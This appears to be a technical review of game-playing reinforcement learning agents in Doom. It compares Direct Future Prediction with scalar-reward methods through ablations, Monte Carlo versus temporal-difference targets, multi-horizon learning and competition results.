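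| Agent | Training targets | Navigation | Battle | Battle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFP (2016) | separate measurements, real outcomes | 84.1 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| Q_MC (2018) | scalar return, real outcomes | 84.4 | 35.9 | 17.5 |
| 20-step Q (2018) | scalar return, TD | 75.7 | 32.4 | 16.0 |
| A3C (2018) | scalar return, TD | 70.8 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| A3C (2016) | scalar return, TD | 59.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

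Amiranashvili and colleagues concluded that DFP "does not crucially depend on a decomposition of the reward" and can do equally well with a scalar. Results from their 20-step Q agent support this. The agent predicts a single value for each action, learned from TD targets that contain 20 steps of real rewards, and in Battle it came within about one frag of DFP.

Q_MC still predicts six numbers for each action, one per horizon, so it isn't quite the single-number agent that the ablation was meant to represent. But a version trained with only one horizon, predicting one number that combines kills, health and ammunition, averaged 30.9 frags in Battle, which is 92% of DFP's score. In the 2016 ablation, the agent that predicted one number for frags alone reached 22% of the full agent's score. The two percentages come from different code and wall textures, so the exact gap means little. Still, a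 gap that wide is hard to explain unless leaving health and ammunition out of the objective caused much of the drop in the ablation.

### Why A3C did so much better

DFP's rival A3C also did better in the 2018 study, averaging 22.1 frags in Battle compared with 5.6 in the 2016 study, although the task and the kind of reward were essentially the same. Amiranashvili and colleagues credited two changes. Their targets included more steps of real rewards, and A3C now received the measurements as input, as DFP already had in 2016. Going from 5 steps of real rewards to 20 extends that part of the target from about 0.6 seconds of game time to 2.3, long enough to include the result of many shots.

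The comparison doesn't separate these two changes. DFP scored only 14% fewer frags without the measurement inputs, so the inputs alone seem unlikely to explain a fourfold improvement, unless A3C depends on them much more than DFP does. Amiranashvili and colleagues also used a larger network than the original A3C network and found that the larger one did as well or better on their tasks.

In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained 20 A3C models for each Battle task, with randomly chosen learning rates and exploration settings, and reported the best results they could get, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the A3C results. But searching over those settings could not make up for short targets or missing inputs.

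With the stronger A3C, DFP's lead in Battle shrinks from a factor of six to about 1.5. In Navigation, where DFP had nothing to split, its lead shrinks from 25 points of health to 13. Most of the sixfold lead, which was the most striking result in favour of predicting measurements, seems to have come from weaknesses in the weaker A3C.

### How good is the match?

Amiranashvili and colleagues compared their own program's scores with DFP's scores from the 2016 study instead of training DFP again. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

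| | DFP | Q_MC |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 51.2 million | 60 million |
| Optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | Adam | RMSProp |
| Copies playing in parallel | 8 | 16 |
| Training examples | random draws from the latest 20,000 steps | each copy's latest 20 steps with known outcomes |
| Ammunition worth as much as one kill | 15 rounds | 20 rounds |
| Reported result | the fully trained network | the best of 24 evaluations in each run |

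Some of these differences favour Q_MC. It trained for 17% longer. Selecting the best evaluation also raises its average, because a snapshot can score highest partly by luck. As a hypothetical example, if the last eight snapshots of a run were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one frag, the best score would be about 1.4 frags too high on average. An effect of that size could explain a good part of Q_MC's 2.4-frag lead over DFP in Battle.

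The effect of the ammunition weight is harder to judge. Amiranashvili and colleagues describe their Battle reward as the one from the 2016 study, but theirs gives ammunition a little less weight, so Q_MC was rewarded slightly less for collecting it. That could free time for shooting or leave the character short of bullets later. The difference is small compared with removing ammunition from the objective altogether.

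Navigation gives a rough check on how much the differences in optimiser, training length and selection matter. Health is the only measurement in that task, so DFP predicts a single quantity at six time offsets and is nearly the same method as Q_MC. They scored 84.1 and 84.4, so the differences had almost no net effect there. (In Navigation, Q_MC's network also received one small extra input, the current time step.) The differences could matter more in Battle, which has 256 actions instead of 8, but they would have to be very large to offset a loss like the one in the ablation. If separate targets were as important as the ablation suggests, combining them should have cut the Battle score roughly in half, to about 15, but Q_MC scored 35.9.

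Q_MC's results are good evidence that separate targets are unnecessary for a high score in the plain Battle maze after 50 or 60 million steps, but this might not hold in other conditions. The 2016 ablation used mazes with changing textures, where the network has to recognise monsters and health kits against unfamiliar walls. If separate targets help by improving the network's visual features, they should help more when the walls keep changing. In a single maze, the network can rely on features that work only there, as DFP's collapse in unfamiliar textures showed. Amiranashvili and colleagues used random textures only in their health-gathering task, where the reward has no separate parts to split.

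Final scores are also a poor measure of how fast an agent learns, and learning speed was part of the original case for predicting measurements. Two agents with equal scores after 60 million steps may have had very different scores after five million.

### Later work on Doom

Later researchers have built on DFP without returning to this comparison. The blog post *direct future prediction* (2017) includes its own implementation and covers a health-gathering task. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019) keeps DFP's separate predictions but changes how the agent chooses its goals. Zhou and colleagues gave their DFP agent scene maps, which changed the network's inputs but not what it learns to predict.

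*Sample Factory* (2020) comes closer because it returned to Battle and Battle 2 with a scalar reward. Its agents received +1 for each monster killed and a small bonus for collecting health and ammunition packs. They scored well above both DFP and the version with scene maps, which shows that agents trained on a scalar reward can play these mazes well.

This result doesn't show whether separate measurements would have helped, hurt or made no difference to the agents in *Sample Factory*, because those agents differed from DFP in almost everything else as well as the reward. *Sample Factory* is a system for very fast training. Its agents learned a policy directly instead of comparing predictions for each action. They saw colour images, had a memory of earlier frames, and chose movement, aiming and shooting through separate outputs instead of picking one of 256 combinations.

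### The same reward, whole or in parts, in other games

Outside Doom, researchers have often divided a reward into components and learned a value for each. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that this makes learning easier because each component usually depends on only a few features of the situation. In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, the value of reaching one pellet depends mostly on where that pellet is. Their agent played the game at an above-human level.

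This is a success for splitting, but the agent's values did not describe one common plan. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the method's training rule with that of a later one, RD². Both use TD targets, with one value $Q_n$ for each reward component $r_n$. They differ in the action they assume for the next situation *s'*:

$$\text{Hybrid:}\quad y_n = r_n + \gamma \max_{a} Q_n(s',a)$$

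$$\text{RD}^2\text{:}\quad y_n = r_n + \gamma\, Q_n(s',a^{*}), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_m Q_m(s',a)$$

The hybrid method computes each component's target as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component alone. RD² computes all the targets using the same next action, the one with the highest total value across components.

At a junction in Doom, an agent might have time to go left for a kill worth 1 or right for health worth 0.8, but not both. Ignoring discounting, the hybrid targets add up to 1.8, because the kill target is calculated for a left turn and the health target for a right turn. The RD² targets add up to 1, the most the agent can get. An agent with the hybrid values might pass up a guaranteed reward of 1.2 to reach the junction. So when the hybrid method beats an ordinary agent, the gain may come from pursuing different values and not just from learning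 the same values in parts. DFP avoids this problem because all its targets come from what happened in the same stretch of play.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) provides a fairer test. It compares a standard method, soft actor-critic (SAC), with SAC-D, a version that learns a separate value for each part of the reward and trains its policy on their sum. In a lunar-landing task, the parts included a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and shaping rewards for staying upright and slowing down. The total reward was the same for both methods.

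MacGlashan and colleagues' first version of SAC-D, which simply gave the network several outputs instead of one, did significantly worse than SAC. They traced this to two problems.

One problem was specific to SAC, which trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate because learned values tend to be too high. Suppose one network predicts 5 for landing and −2 for fuel, a total of 3, and the other predicts 4 and −1.5, a total of 2.5. Taking the lower number for each part gives 4 and −2, which add up to 2, less than either network's total. The corrected version uses all the predictions from the network with the lower total.

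The other problem is that the gradients of the different parts can conflict, as with auxiliary tasks, and one part can dominate if its gradient is much larger. This could affect any network with several outputs, including DFP's. MacGlashan and colleagues dealt with it using a training rule that adjusts each update to help the component that is improving least.

With both corrections, the split agent did slightly better than SAC on average over eight tasks, though its scores varied more. It was clearly better at one task, in which a two-legged robot has to walk over obstacles. On another, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant, the split agent without the second correction did worse than every other version. The researchers wanted separate values so that designers could see why an agent behaves as it does. They had not set out to beat SAC, and they make no strong claim about when splitting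 improves performance. They also kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for SAC, so the split agent might do better with its own tuning.

These results suggest that splitting a reward does not reliably help and carries some risk, even when the objective stays the same, but they may understate its value in Doom. Tasks like these normally give the agent a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, so it has little to learn about vision. A Doom agent has to find monsters and health kits in an image, so the extra targets from a split reward could help it more.

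### The missing control

The 2016 ablation varied the targets and the objective together. Separating their effects would take four agents, but the study trained only two. All scores here come from textured Battle mazes and use six time offsets.

| | Objective includes health, ammunition and frags | Objective is frags alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate targets for all three measurements | 22.6 | missing |
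| One target, equal to the objective | missing | 10.3 |

The agent in the lower left matters most. It would pursue the standard Battle goal but learn only the combined number. Q_MC plays that role in the plain maze, with different code and a slightly different reward. No published study seems to have trained such an agent alongside full DFP in the same program and the same textured mazes.

DFP would need very little change for this. A researcher could replace the three prediction targets with one combined quantity:

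$$c_t = \text{frags}_t + \frac{\text{health}_t}{60} + \frac{\text{ammunition}_t}{15}$$

The network would predict the change in *c* at the same six offsets and still receive all three measurements as inputs. The optimiser, the memory of past steps, the exploration schedule and the number of training steps would stay the same. The network would make 6 predictions per action instead of 18, which would shrink the last layer but not the image-processing layers. Each version would need its own learning-rate search, since a rate tuned for 18 targets may not suit 6.

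If this agent averaged about 22 frags in the textured mazes, the ablation's lower score would be due to the objective, and separate targets would add nothing to the final score there. If it averaged about 10, the original conclusion would be right, and Q_MC's success would depend on the plain maze or on some other difference between the programs. A score in between would show how much each change contributed.

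The upper right agent would also test the effect of the objective, by training with all three targets while pursuing only kills. If it too finished its episodes without ammunition and scored about 10, then learning to predict supplies does not help an agent whose objective leaves them out.

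## How much of the gain comes from real outcomes and several time horizons

Direct Future Prediction (DFP) beat the competing methods in Navigation with a single measurement, so predicting many measurements can't be the whole reason for its success. DQN and A3C learned from TD targets, while DFP learned from what actually happened later and made every prediction at six time offsets. Amiranashvili and colleagues tested these two features with Q_MC, which keeps both but predicts a scalar return.

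### Luck in long targets, error in bootstrapped ones

A long Monte Carlo target contains a lot of luck, and a TD target contains any error in the estimate it uses for later rewards. If each step adds independent noise, doubling the horizon of a Monte Carlo target doubles its variance without increasing the effect of the action being evaluated. This makes it harder for an agent to choose among the 256 actions in Battle, whose values differ only slightly.

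Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh worked out this trade-off in 2000 for an agent that keeps its values in a table and follows a fixed policy. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, start from their result, which has the form

$$\Delta_{T+1} \le \varepsilon_k + \gamma^{k}\,\Delta_T$$

Here $\Delta_T$ is the largest error in the table after *T* rounds of updates, *k* is the number of real rewards in each target, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error due to luck in those rewards. A larger *k* raises $\varepsilon_k$ but shrinks the initial error faster. Ignoring $\varepsilon_k$, with γ = 0.99 an agent needs about 230 rounds of one-step targets to cut its initial error to a tenth, but only 12 rounds of 20-step targets.

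Pan and Schölkopf explain why TD targets vary less. When several attempts from one situation lead to different later situations, each later situation already has an estimate built from earlier attempts, so averaging those estimates uses more experience than the new attempts alone. They prove that after many rounds TD's variance is never higher than Monte Carlo's. The proof assumes that the agent keeps a table with an entry for each situation and keeps returning to exactly the same situations. A Doom agent hardly ever receives the same image twice, so its network has to learn which images are alike before it can pool experience like this.

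In Doom, Amiranashvili and colleagues found that TD worked best with a mixture of real rewards and estimated value. They varied the number of real rewards in their Q agent's targets on three tasks, and 20 worked best on all three. Q_MC instead limits the effect of luck with a finite horizon, and its scores dropped when that horizon exceeded 32 steps.

### Controlled tests in Doom

In their main experiments, the researchers changed one property of a health-gathering task at a time. They compared Q_MC with Q and A3C agents whose TD targets contained either 5 or 20 real rewards. All the agents ran in the same program with the same image-processing layers. The score in the Doom versions is average health at the end of an episode.

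In the basic task, where each health kit gives a reward of +1, Q_MC, 20-step Q and 20-step A3C finished within 4% of each other. The researchers then used the change in health, a noisier signal, as the reward. Q_MC stayed within 1% of its earlier score, while the TD agents did significantly worse, especially with 5-step targets. Part of the reason may be that health drops every eighth step. A 32-step total nearly always contains four of these drops, so they hardly change the differences between targets, but a 5-step total contains one or none, depending on where it starts.

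Every agent scored lower when the health gain and its reward came some steps after the character picked up a kit. A delay of two steps, about a fifth of a second, lowered scores by 8–12% for Q_MC and the 20-step agents, and by 30–40% for the 5-step agents. With a delay of eight steps, Q_MC and the 20-step agents scored 30–70% lower, and the 5-step agents could hardly survive an episode. At 32 steps, all the agents failed. Q_MC scored highest at every delay where any agent could still learn.

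It makes sense that the 5-step agents struggle with an eight-step delay, because their targets end before the reward arrives. The estimate that completes each target is based on an image in which the kit has gone and a health reading that has not yet risen. The network has no memory of earlier images, so it has almost no sign that a reward is coming. A 32-step Monte Carlo target is long enough to include the reward itself.

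Q_MC matched 20-step Q and clearly beat A3C when rewards were sparse, even though it ignores everything beyond 32 steps. To make rewards sparser, the researchers cut the number of kits in the maze from 16 to 4, and then to 2, and slowed the loss of health to keep the achievable reward the same. With two kits, even a human player needs 44 steps on average to get from one to the next.

If kits turned up at random moments, 44 steps apart on average, about half the gaps would be 32 steps or shorter. The agent also makes a new prediction at every step, so it can find kits without foreseeing a whole route. It needs to recognise a kit when one comes into view, and to learn that entering a new corridor makes finding one in the next few seconds more likely. A short horizon would matter more if the agent remembered a kit 50 steps away and had to decide whether to go back for it, but it has no such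 memory.

Q_MC did badly when the reward came at the end of an episode. The researchers changed the four-kit maze so that each episode ended after the agent had collected a set number of kits.

| Episode ends after | Q_MC | 20-step Q | 5-step Q | 20-step A3C | 5-step A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kit | 43.3 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| 2 kits | 64.0 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 58.2 | 52.3 |
| 3 kits | 64.1 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 53.7 | 45.7 |
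| No limit on kits | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 34.1 |

According to Amiranashvili and colleagues, a final reward contributes to only one Q_MC update per episode because Q_MC skips training examples that run past the end of the episode, while TD carries that reward back to every earlier step. The one-kit task itself was not hard, since a 20-step Q agent trained without the limit scored 75.9 on it with no further training. So part of Q_MC's difficulty comes from how it handles the end of an episode. Counting the missing steps as zero reward might have helped, though a kit more than 32 steps away would still have been out of range.

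The last of these tests varied how hard the agent's input was to interpret. 5-step targets worked best in the two simplest versions, where the agent moved around an 8 × 8 grid and received the kits' positions directly, as coordinates or marked squares. In the first-person maze, the 5-step agents did worse than the others, which were about equal. When the maze's wall textures changed after every episode, with 90 possible versions, Q_MC did best.

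The grid and the maze differ in more than appearance, because only an agent in the grid knows where every kit is. Comparing plain with changing textures isolates the effect of appearance better, and this comparison also favours Q_MC. The researchers' explanation is that a network learning to interpret images needs reliable targets, and real outcomes are more reliable than the network's own predictions.

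### Freezing the perception layers

To test that explanation, Amiranashvili and colleagues separated learning to perceive from learning to act. A fully trained agent played Battle with its policy fixed, and new networks learned to predict the returns that followed. One network learned from Q_MC's targets and another from those of 20-step Q. Because the same policy chose the actions for both, neither network could benefit from better play.

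After 20 million steps, the researchers froze the layers that process the image and the measurements. They reset the top two layers, which turn the resulting features into action values, and trained only those for another 40 million steps, again with either method. This covered every pairing of a method for learning the features with a method for learning control. The scores are average frags.

| How the features were trained | Control learned with 20-step Q | Control learned with Q_MC |
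|---|---|---|
| 20-step Q | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Q_MC, six horizons | 31.8 | 35.2 |
| Q_MC, one horizon | 30.8 | 30.6 |

Features trained with Q_MC added 13.8 frags when control was learned with 20-step Q, and 15.3 when it was learned with Q_MC. Changing the control method changed the score by only 1.9 to 3.4 frags. The researchers repeated the experiment with a 20-step Q agent playing during the first stage. Q_MC features again led to about 30 frags, compared with 16 to 20 for the others.

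Q_MC normally predicts returns over six horizons, but this is very unlikely to be the only reason its features were better. With one horizon, its features still gave 10.7 to 12.8 frags more than those of 20-step Q. The extra horizons may have helped when Q_MC learned the control (35.2 frags with six horizons against 30.6 with one). However, the six-horizon result fell to 30.4 when the other agent played in the first stage, so a difference of that size may be chance.

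This is the best evidence that DFP's kind of target helped it, but it needs two qualifications. First, 20-step Q reached 32.4 frags in ordinary training, when all its layers kept learning as its play improved, so TD can also produce good features. Second, besides being made differently, the targets measure different things. Q_MC predicts the reward over the next 32 steps, while 20-step Q predicts discounted reward to the end of the episode. The shorter horizon might be easier to learn from, whether or not the targets involve bootstrapping.

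### One horizon or several

The researchers also retrained the complete agents with a single horizon. A similar comparison was possible for 20-step Q, which normally mixes targets containing 1 to 20 real rewards. These targets all estimate the same return, so it can train one prediction on all of them. Q_MC cannot mix lengths this way because each horizon defines a different quantity.

| Agent | Basic health gathering | Four kits | Battle |
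|---|---|---|---|
| Q_MC, six horizons | 77.1 | 56.3 | 35.9 |
| Q_MC, one horizon | 78.2 | 55.9 | 30.9 |
| 20-step Q, mixed lengths | 78.3 | 55.3 | 32.4 |
| 20-step Q, always 20 steps | 69.0 | 45.5 | 23.5 |

Using several horizons instead of one made almost no difference to Q_MC in health gathering but added 5 frags, or 16%, in Battle. Part of that gain may come from a change in objective, because the weighted mixture of horizons favours early kills, while a single horizon counts a kill at step 2 the same as one at step 30. DFP also scored lower when tested with a single offset, and part of that drop may have the same cause.

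The comparison between the two single-length agents favours real outcomes more, with Q_MC leading by 7 to 10 points on every task. Mixing the lengths removes that lead in health gathering and reduces it to 3.5 frags in Battle.

These effects are modest compared with DFP's 28-frag lead over A3C in 2016. The choice of baseline mattered more. With the same scalar reward and 20-step TD targets, the Q agent scored 10 more frags than A3C in Battle.

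### Atari

On five Atari games, Q_MC did worse overall than the TD agents.

| Game | Q_MC | 20-step Q | 20-step A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 12,708 | 4,276 | 2,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,221 | 1,888 | 1,952 |
| Frostbite | 1,311 | 3,875 | 202 |
| Pong | −4.2 | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| Beam Rider | 1,839 | 9,088 | 7,190 |

Q_MC beat 20-step Q only on Seaquest, where it scored three times as much. Amiranashvili and colleagues suggest that Q_MC's trouble with the ends of episodes explains some of the losses. They also point out that Atari images are simpler than first-person views and that an agent can memorise the situations in some of these games, which would make good features less of an advantage. They did not test either explanation on Atari, so the results mainly show that Q_MC's success in Doom does not carry over to games in general.

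### Learning values over several horizons

Later researchers combined several horizons with TD targets, so real outcomes are not necessary for predicting at more than one time-scale. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a separate value for each horizon. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which uses the method, gives the target for horizon *h* as

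$$y_h = r + \gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')$$

where *s'* and *a'* are the next situation and action. The 32-step prediction learns from the next reward plus the 31-step prediction one step later, and so on down to a one-step prediction that uses only a real reward. No prediction ever serves as its own target, which prevents the feedback loops that can make bootstrapping unstable. A Doom agent with these targets would predict the same quantities as Q_MC by TD, and so settle whether the better features came from real outcomes or from the shorter horizon. The method appeared a year after the Doom study.

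Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, learned several values at once for a different reason. People and animals tend to discount a reward delayed by *t* steps by a factor of about 1/(1 + *kt*) instead of γ^*t*, and an agent can approximate this by combining values for many discount factors. Their agent shared one set of features among all these values and beat Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, on 14 of 19 Atari games. A version that learned the same values but acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so the gain came from training the features on several horizons as an auxiliary task, not from the change in discounting.

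The benefit depended on the rest of the agent. Adding Rainbow's prioritised replay, which trains more often on surprising experience, made the multi-horizon agent worse on four of the ten games tested. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, learning values for several discount factors gives no benefit over a single task if the network has infinitely many outputs. Real networks have few outputs, so any gain may depend on those outputs starting from different weights and pushing the features in different directions.

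*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) offers another reason for a gain, which is that short horizons provide steadier targets. If the network's estimate of a situation 32 steps ahead changes, today's target changes by γ³² times as much, which is 0.72 for γ = 0.99 but only 0.03 for γ = 0.9. The paper's agent has four networks with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps, and only the 100-step network chooses actions. Each network passes its features to the one with the next longer horizon, but errors from a longer horizon never alter the features of a shorter one.

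This agent improved on a single-horizon agent in 40 of 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, a single-horizon network with the same number of parameters scored 0.126 lower on average. Giving all four networks the longest horizon lowered the score by 0.060, so about half of the advantage depended on the shorter horizons and the rest on the chain of networks. One large shared network that predicted all four horizons, much as Fedus and colleagues' agent did, came within 0.036 of the full system's score. All these agents used bootstrapped targets.

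### Monte Carlo and TD targets in recent work

Long stretches of real reward can help even when the agent has no images to interpret, although Amiranashvili and colleagues attribute Q_MC's success to better perception. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed images from their experiments to isolate the effect of a task's length. In one test, agents had to open a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, where a wrong action sent them back to the start. Agents with 1-step and 64-step targets matched their own TD targets about equally well, but the 1-step agent's values were much less accurate because small errors accumulated from one estimate to the next. Larger networks did little to reduce these errors. Longer targets also improved results on many simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps.

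Those agents learned from recorded behaviour, which creates a different problem if some of the recorded actions were poor. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, approximate the squared error at the start of a task as

$$\frac{H}{n}\,L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{2} H^{2}\,\bar{A}^{2}$$

where *H* is the length of the task, *n* is the number of real rewards in a target, *L* is the average squared error against the targets, and $\bar{A}$ is how much worse the recorded actions are, on average, than those of the policy under evaluation. Longer targets reduce the first term and increase the second.

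The method extends a target through a recorded action only if the network assigns that action at least as high a value as several alternatives. It succeeded on 74% of attempts in six groups of robot tasks, compared with 49% for fixed 8-step targets. Yet 77% of its targets contained just one real reward. A version that always used the long targets did worst.

This problem affects DFP and Q_MC less because they learn from their own recent play. DFP keeps only its latest 20,000 steps, so apart from deliberate random moves, the actions that produced its targets are close to those it would choose now. An agent that learned from a large store of old games could not rely on real outcomes as safely.

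In theory, TD has another advantage because it can join parts of different episodes. If one episode leads from A to B and another from B to C, the estimate at B connects them, while a Monte Carlo target contains only events from a single episode. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a grid where an agent carries boxes to targets. The agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD agent was nearly perfect and the Monte Carlo agents did much worse, but with four boxes the TD agent failed completely.

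In another test, the agents practised moving two boxes while a third was already in place, then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo agents also did well, presumably because their networks gave similar outputs for similar situations. For both kinds of agent, larger networks narrowed the gap between practice and test performance more than the choice of target did. But the grid is simple and fully visible, so these results provide little evidence about perception.

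TD can also outperform Monte Carlo with visual input. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that TD was better at estimating, partway through a robot's attempt, how likely it was to succeed. Ideal TD and Monte Carlo targets have the same average in this task, but the TD targets vary less. The estimates were judged by how consistently they followed the robot's progress, which TD encourages directly by making successive estimates agree. The Monte Carlo target was also the success or failure of the whole attempt, which is noisier and covers a much longer period than the 32 steps that Q_MC predicts.

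## Does the advantage last when agents get more experience?

The Doom agents described so far trained for 50 or 60 million steps. A gap between their scores at that point could have two explanations. Predicting measurements might only make an agent learn faster, in which case an agent trained on a scalar reward would reach the same level with more play. Or the richer signal from measurements might lead to skills that the scalar-reward agent never acquires, and the gap would then remain however long both trained.

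For a fixed goal, an agent trained only on reward should in theory catch up, because separate predictions of the measurements and a single prediction of their combined value rank actions identically once learning is perfect. In practice, UNREAL, which also trains on auxiliary tasks, matched A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps and finished well above it, though a longer run might have narrowed that lead.

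### The Visual Doom AI Competitions

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two contests, held in 2016 and 2017, in which bots fought one another in Doom. The bots received only the picture and numbers shown to any player. Each bot's score, counted in frags, was its kills minus its suicides. Dosovitskiy and Koltun entered a Direct Future Prediction (DFP) agent called IntelAct in the harder of the two tracks, which used maps that the bots had never played. The table shows the leading bots in that track.

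| Year | Bot | Frags | Kills | Suicides | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | IntelAct | 256 | 297 | 41 | 83 |
| 2016 | Arnold | 164 | 167 | 3 | 5 |
| 2016 | TUHO | 51 | 73 | 22 | 77 |
| 2017 | Arnold4 | 275 | 275 | 0 | 220 |
| 2017 | YanShi | 273 | 275 | 2 | 186 |
| 2017 | IntelAct | 221 | 241 | 20 | 247 |
| 2017 | Marvin | 193 | 216 | 23 | 195 |

IntelAct won clearly in 2016, but most of its overall lead over Arnold came from a single map. It killed more opponents than Arnold on each of the three maps, although its 17 suicides on one of them put it slightly behind in frags there.

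The two bots also differed in much more than their training signal. Arnold was the entry from Lample and Chaplot, whose network learned to detect enemies as an auxiliary task. Arnold used one network to move around and another to fight, and its developers hardcoded it to crouch all the time. No bot could aim up or down, so many shots missed Arnold, and it died only five times in two hours. Dosovitskiy and Koltun hardcoded IntelAct's choice of weapon, but the bot learned everything else by playing. Every bot started with a pistol on maps that contained better weapons, so a good rule for switching may have helped IntelAct a lot.

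Wu and Tian's bot F1, trained with A3C on a scalar reward, won the other 2016 track, which used a known map. F1 did not play against IntelAct in either year, so the contests provide no direct comparison between DFP and the strongest A3C bot of 2016.

In 2017, the organisers entered the previous year's winners again as baselines. They had also given the other teams access to these bots, so a team could train against IntelAct before facing it. New rules banned crouching and made bots wait ten seconds after each death, and the maps were smaller.

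The crouching ban took away Arnold's main protection, but its successor Arnold4 still won. Lample and Chaplot had dropped the separate navigation network, let the bot sidestep, hardcoded its weapon choice, and made it run straight ahead whenever it had stood still for about a second. YanShi combined an object detector, a mapping system, a search algorithm and hand-written rules with code from a 2016 winner. According to Wydmuch and colleagues, that code came from IntelAct in this track, although a table in their paper lists A3C as the method. If the description is right, two of the top three bots in 2017 used DFP.

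In 2017, IntelAct picked up more ammunition and weapons than either bot ranked above it, and about 31% of its attacks did damage, almost the same share as Arnold4's. But it died more often than any other bot in the track. This could be due to its training, its hardcoded parts or a year of preparation by its rivals.

The rankings do not include how long each bot trained, so we cannot tell from them how more experience would have affected DFP. However, they show that bots trained on scalar rewards, with some engineering, could overtake a DFP agent within a year. All the bots were still weaker than people. One of the organisers could consistently beat every 2017 bot with some effort.

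### Sample Factory: a scalar reward and far more play

DFP's 51.2 million training steps cover about 205 million frames of Doom, because each action lasts four frames. Koltun later worked on *Sample Factory*, a system that runs the game, chooses actions and updates the network in separate processes, so that none has to wait for the others. On one machine with a single graphics processor, it trained agents in a simplified version of Battle at up to 146,551 frames a second. At that speed, DFP's entire training would take about 23 minutes.

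The agents in *Sample Factory* received a reward of +1 per kill and a small bonus for supplies, and they clearly outscored DFP's averages of 33.5 frags in Battle and 16.5 in Battle 2. The paper shows these results as learning curves from four runs, without a table of final scores.

Agents trained with a later version of the program give a rough idea of the scale. Hugging Face's *sample factory 2 doom battle* lists a mean reward of 56.2 for one Battle agent. For Battle 2, Hugging Face's *doom battle2 3333* and *doom battle2 1111* list 47.2 and 35.1. These figures are rewards, not kill counts, and may include bonuses for pickups. Both Battle 2 entries list a spread of zero, as a single test episode would produce, so the 12-point difference between them may be luck.

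The *Sample Factory* agents still used measurements. They received health and ammunition as inputs, and the bonuses rewarded them for collecting supplies, much as the health and ammunition terms did in DFP's objective. But they had no separate prediction target for each measurement.

Their memory, colour images and separate controls also gave them advantages unrelated to the reward. The aiming output had 21 choices, from 12.5 degrees left to 12.5 degrees right, whereas DFP's agent could only press a button to turn.

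DFP would have trouble with such fine control, because it predicts every target for every combination of buttons. In Battle, that means 256 × 18 = 4,608 numbers at each step. The most complex *Sample Factory* tasks allow 12,096 combinations, for which DFP would have to predict 217,728 numbers. A policy that chooses each part of the action separately needs only 41 outputs. DFP needs so many because it chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. A policy network could predict health and ammunition as an auxiliary task and still have a manageable number of outputs.

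These agents surpassed DFP's 2016 level with a scalar reward, but DFP might also have improved with a memory, finer controls and more play. Final scores alone cannot show whether the scalar agents caught up with a faster learner or overtook one that had reached its limit. To find out, researchers would need to train the same network with each signal until neither agent improved, then compare the learning curves.

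### Doom against opponents that fight back

*Sample Factory* also introduced two harder tasks on large multiplayer maps: Deathmatch, with several opponents, and Duel, with one. Here each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, or more than two years of game time, which is about 12 times as much as DFP. The reward included penalties for dying and for switching weapons too often, and bonuses for damaging opponents and picking up new weapons.

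Eight agents trained at once for each task, and the system judged them by their total kills. Every five million frames, it randomly changed some settings of the weaker agents, including the weights in their reward, and replaced the worst agents with copies of better ones. The designer therefore did not have to guess the right weights for the scalar reward in advance, which is one of the difficulties that separate measurements avoid.

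The best agents won every match against the game's built-in bots at the highest difficulty. They averaged 80.5 frags to the bots' 12.6 in Deathmatch, and 34.7 to 3.6 in Duel. The bots had full access to the game state, while the agents had only the picture and the displayed numbers.

The researchers then trained eight new Duel agents against one another. In 100 matches against the best agent trained on built-in bots, the best of the eight won 78, lost three and drew 19. Both agents had trained with a scalar reward for the same number of frames, so the large difference came mostly from their opponents. Opponents that improve along with an agent keep the task difficult, whereas an agent that already wins every match has little left to learn from them, whatever its training signal.

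As of 2020, the self-play agents still played worse than expert humans. *Sample Factory* cites sound as one reason, since an expert can locate an opponent by the sound of gunfire or of an item being picked up.

### First-person agents since then

In other games, agents trained on rewards have reached the highest human level. AlphaStar became a grandmaster at *StarCraft II*, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*). AlphaStar learned first from records of human games, then from reward. These results are strong evidence that a scalar reward does not limit how well an agent can eventually play. They are weaker evidence about learning to see, because both agents received structured data about the game instead of first-person images.

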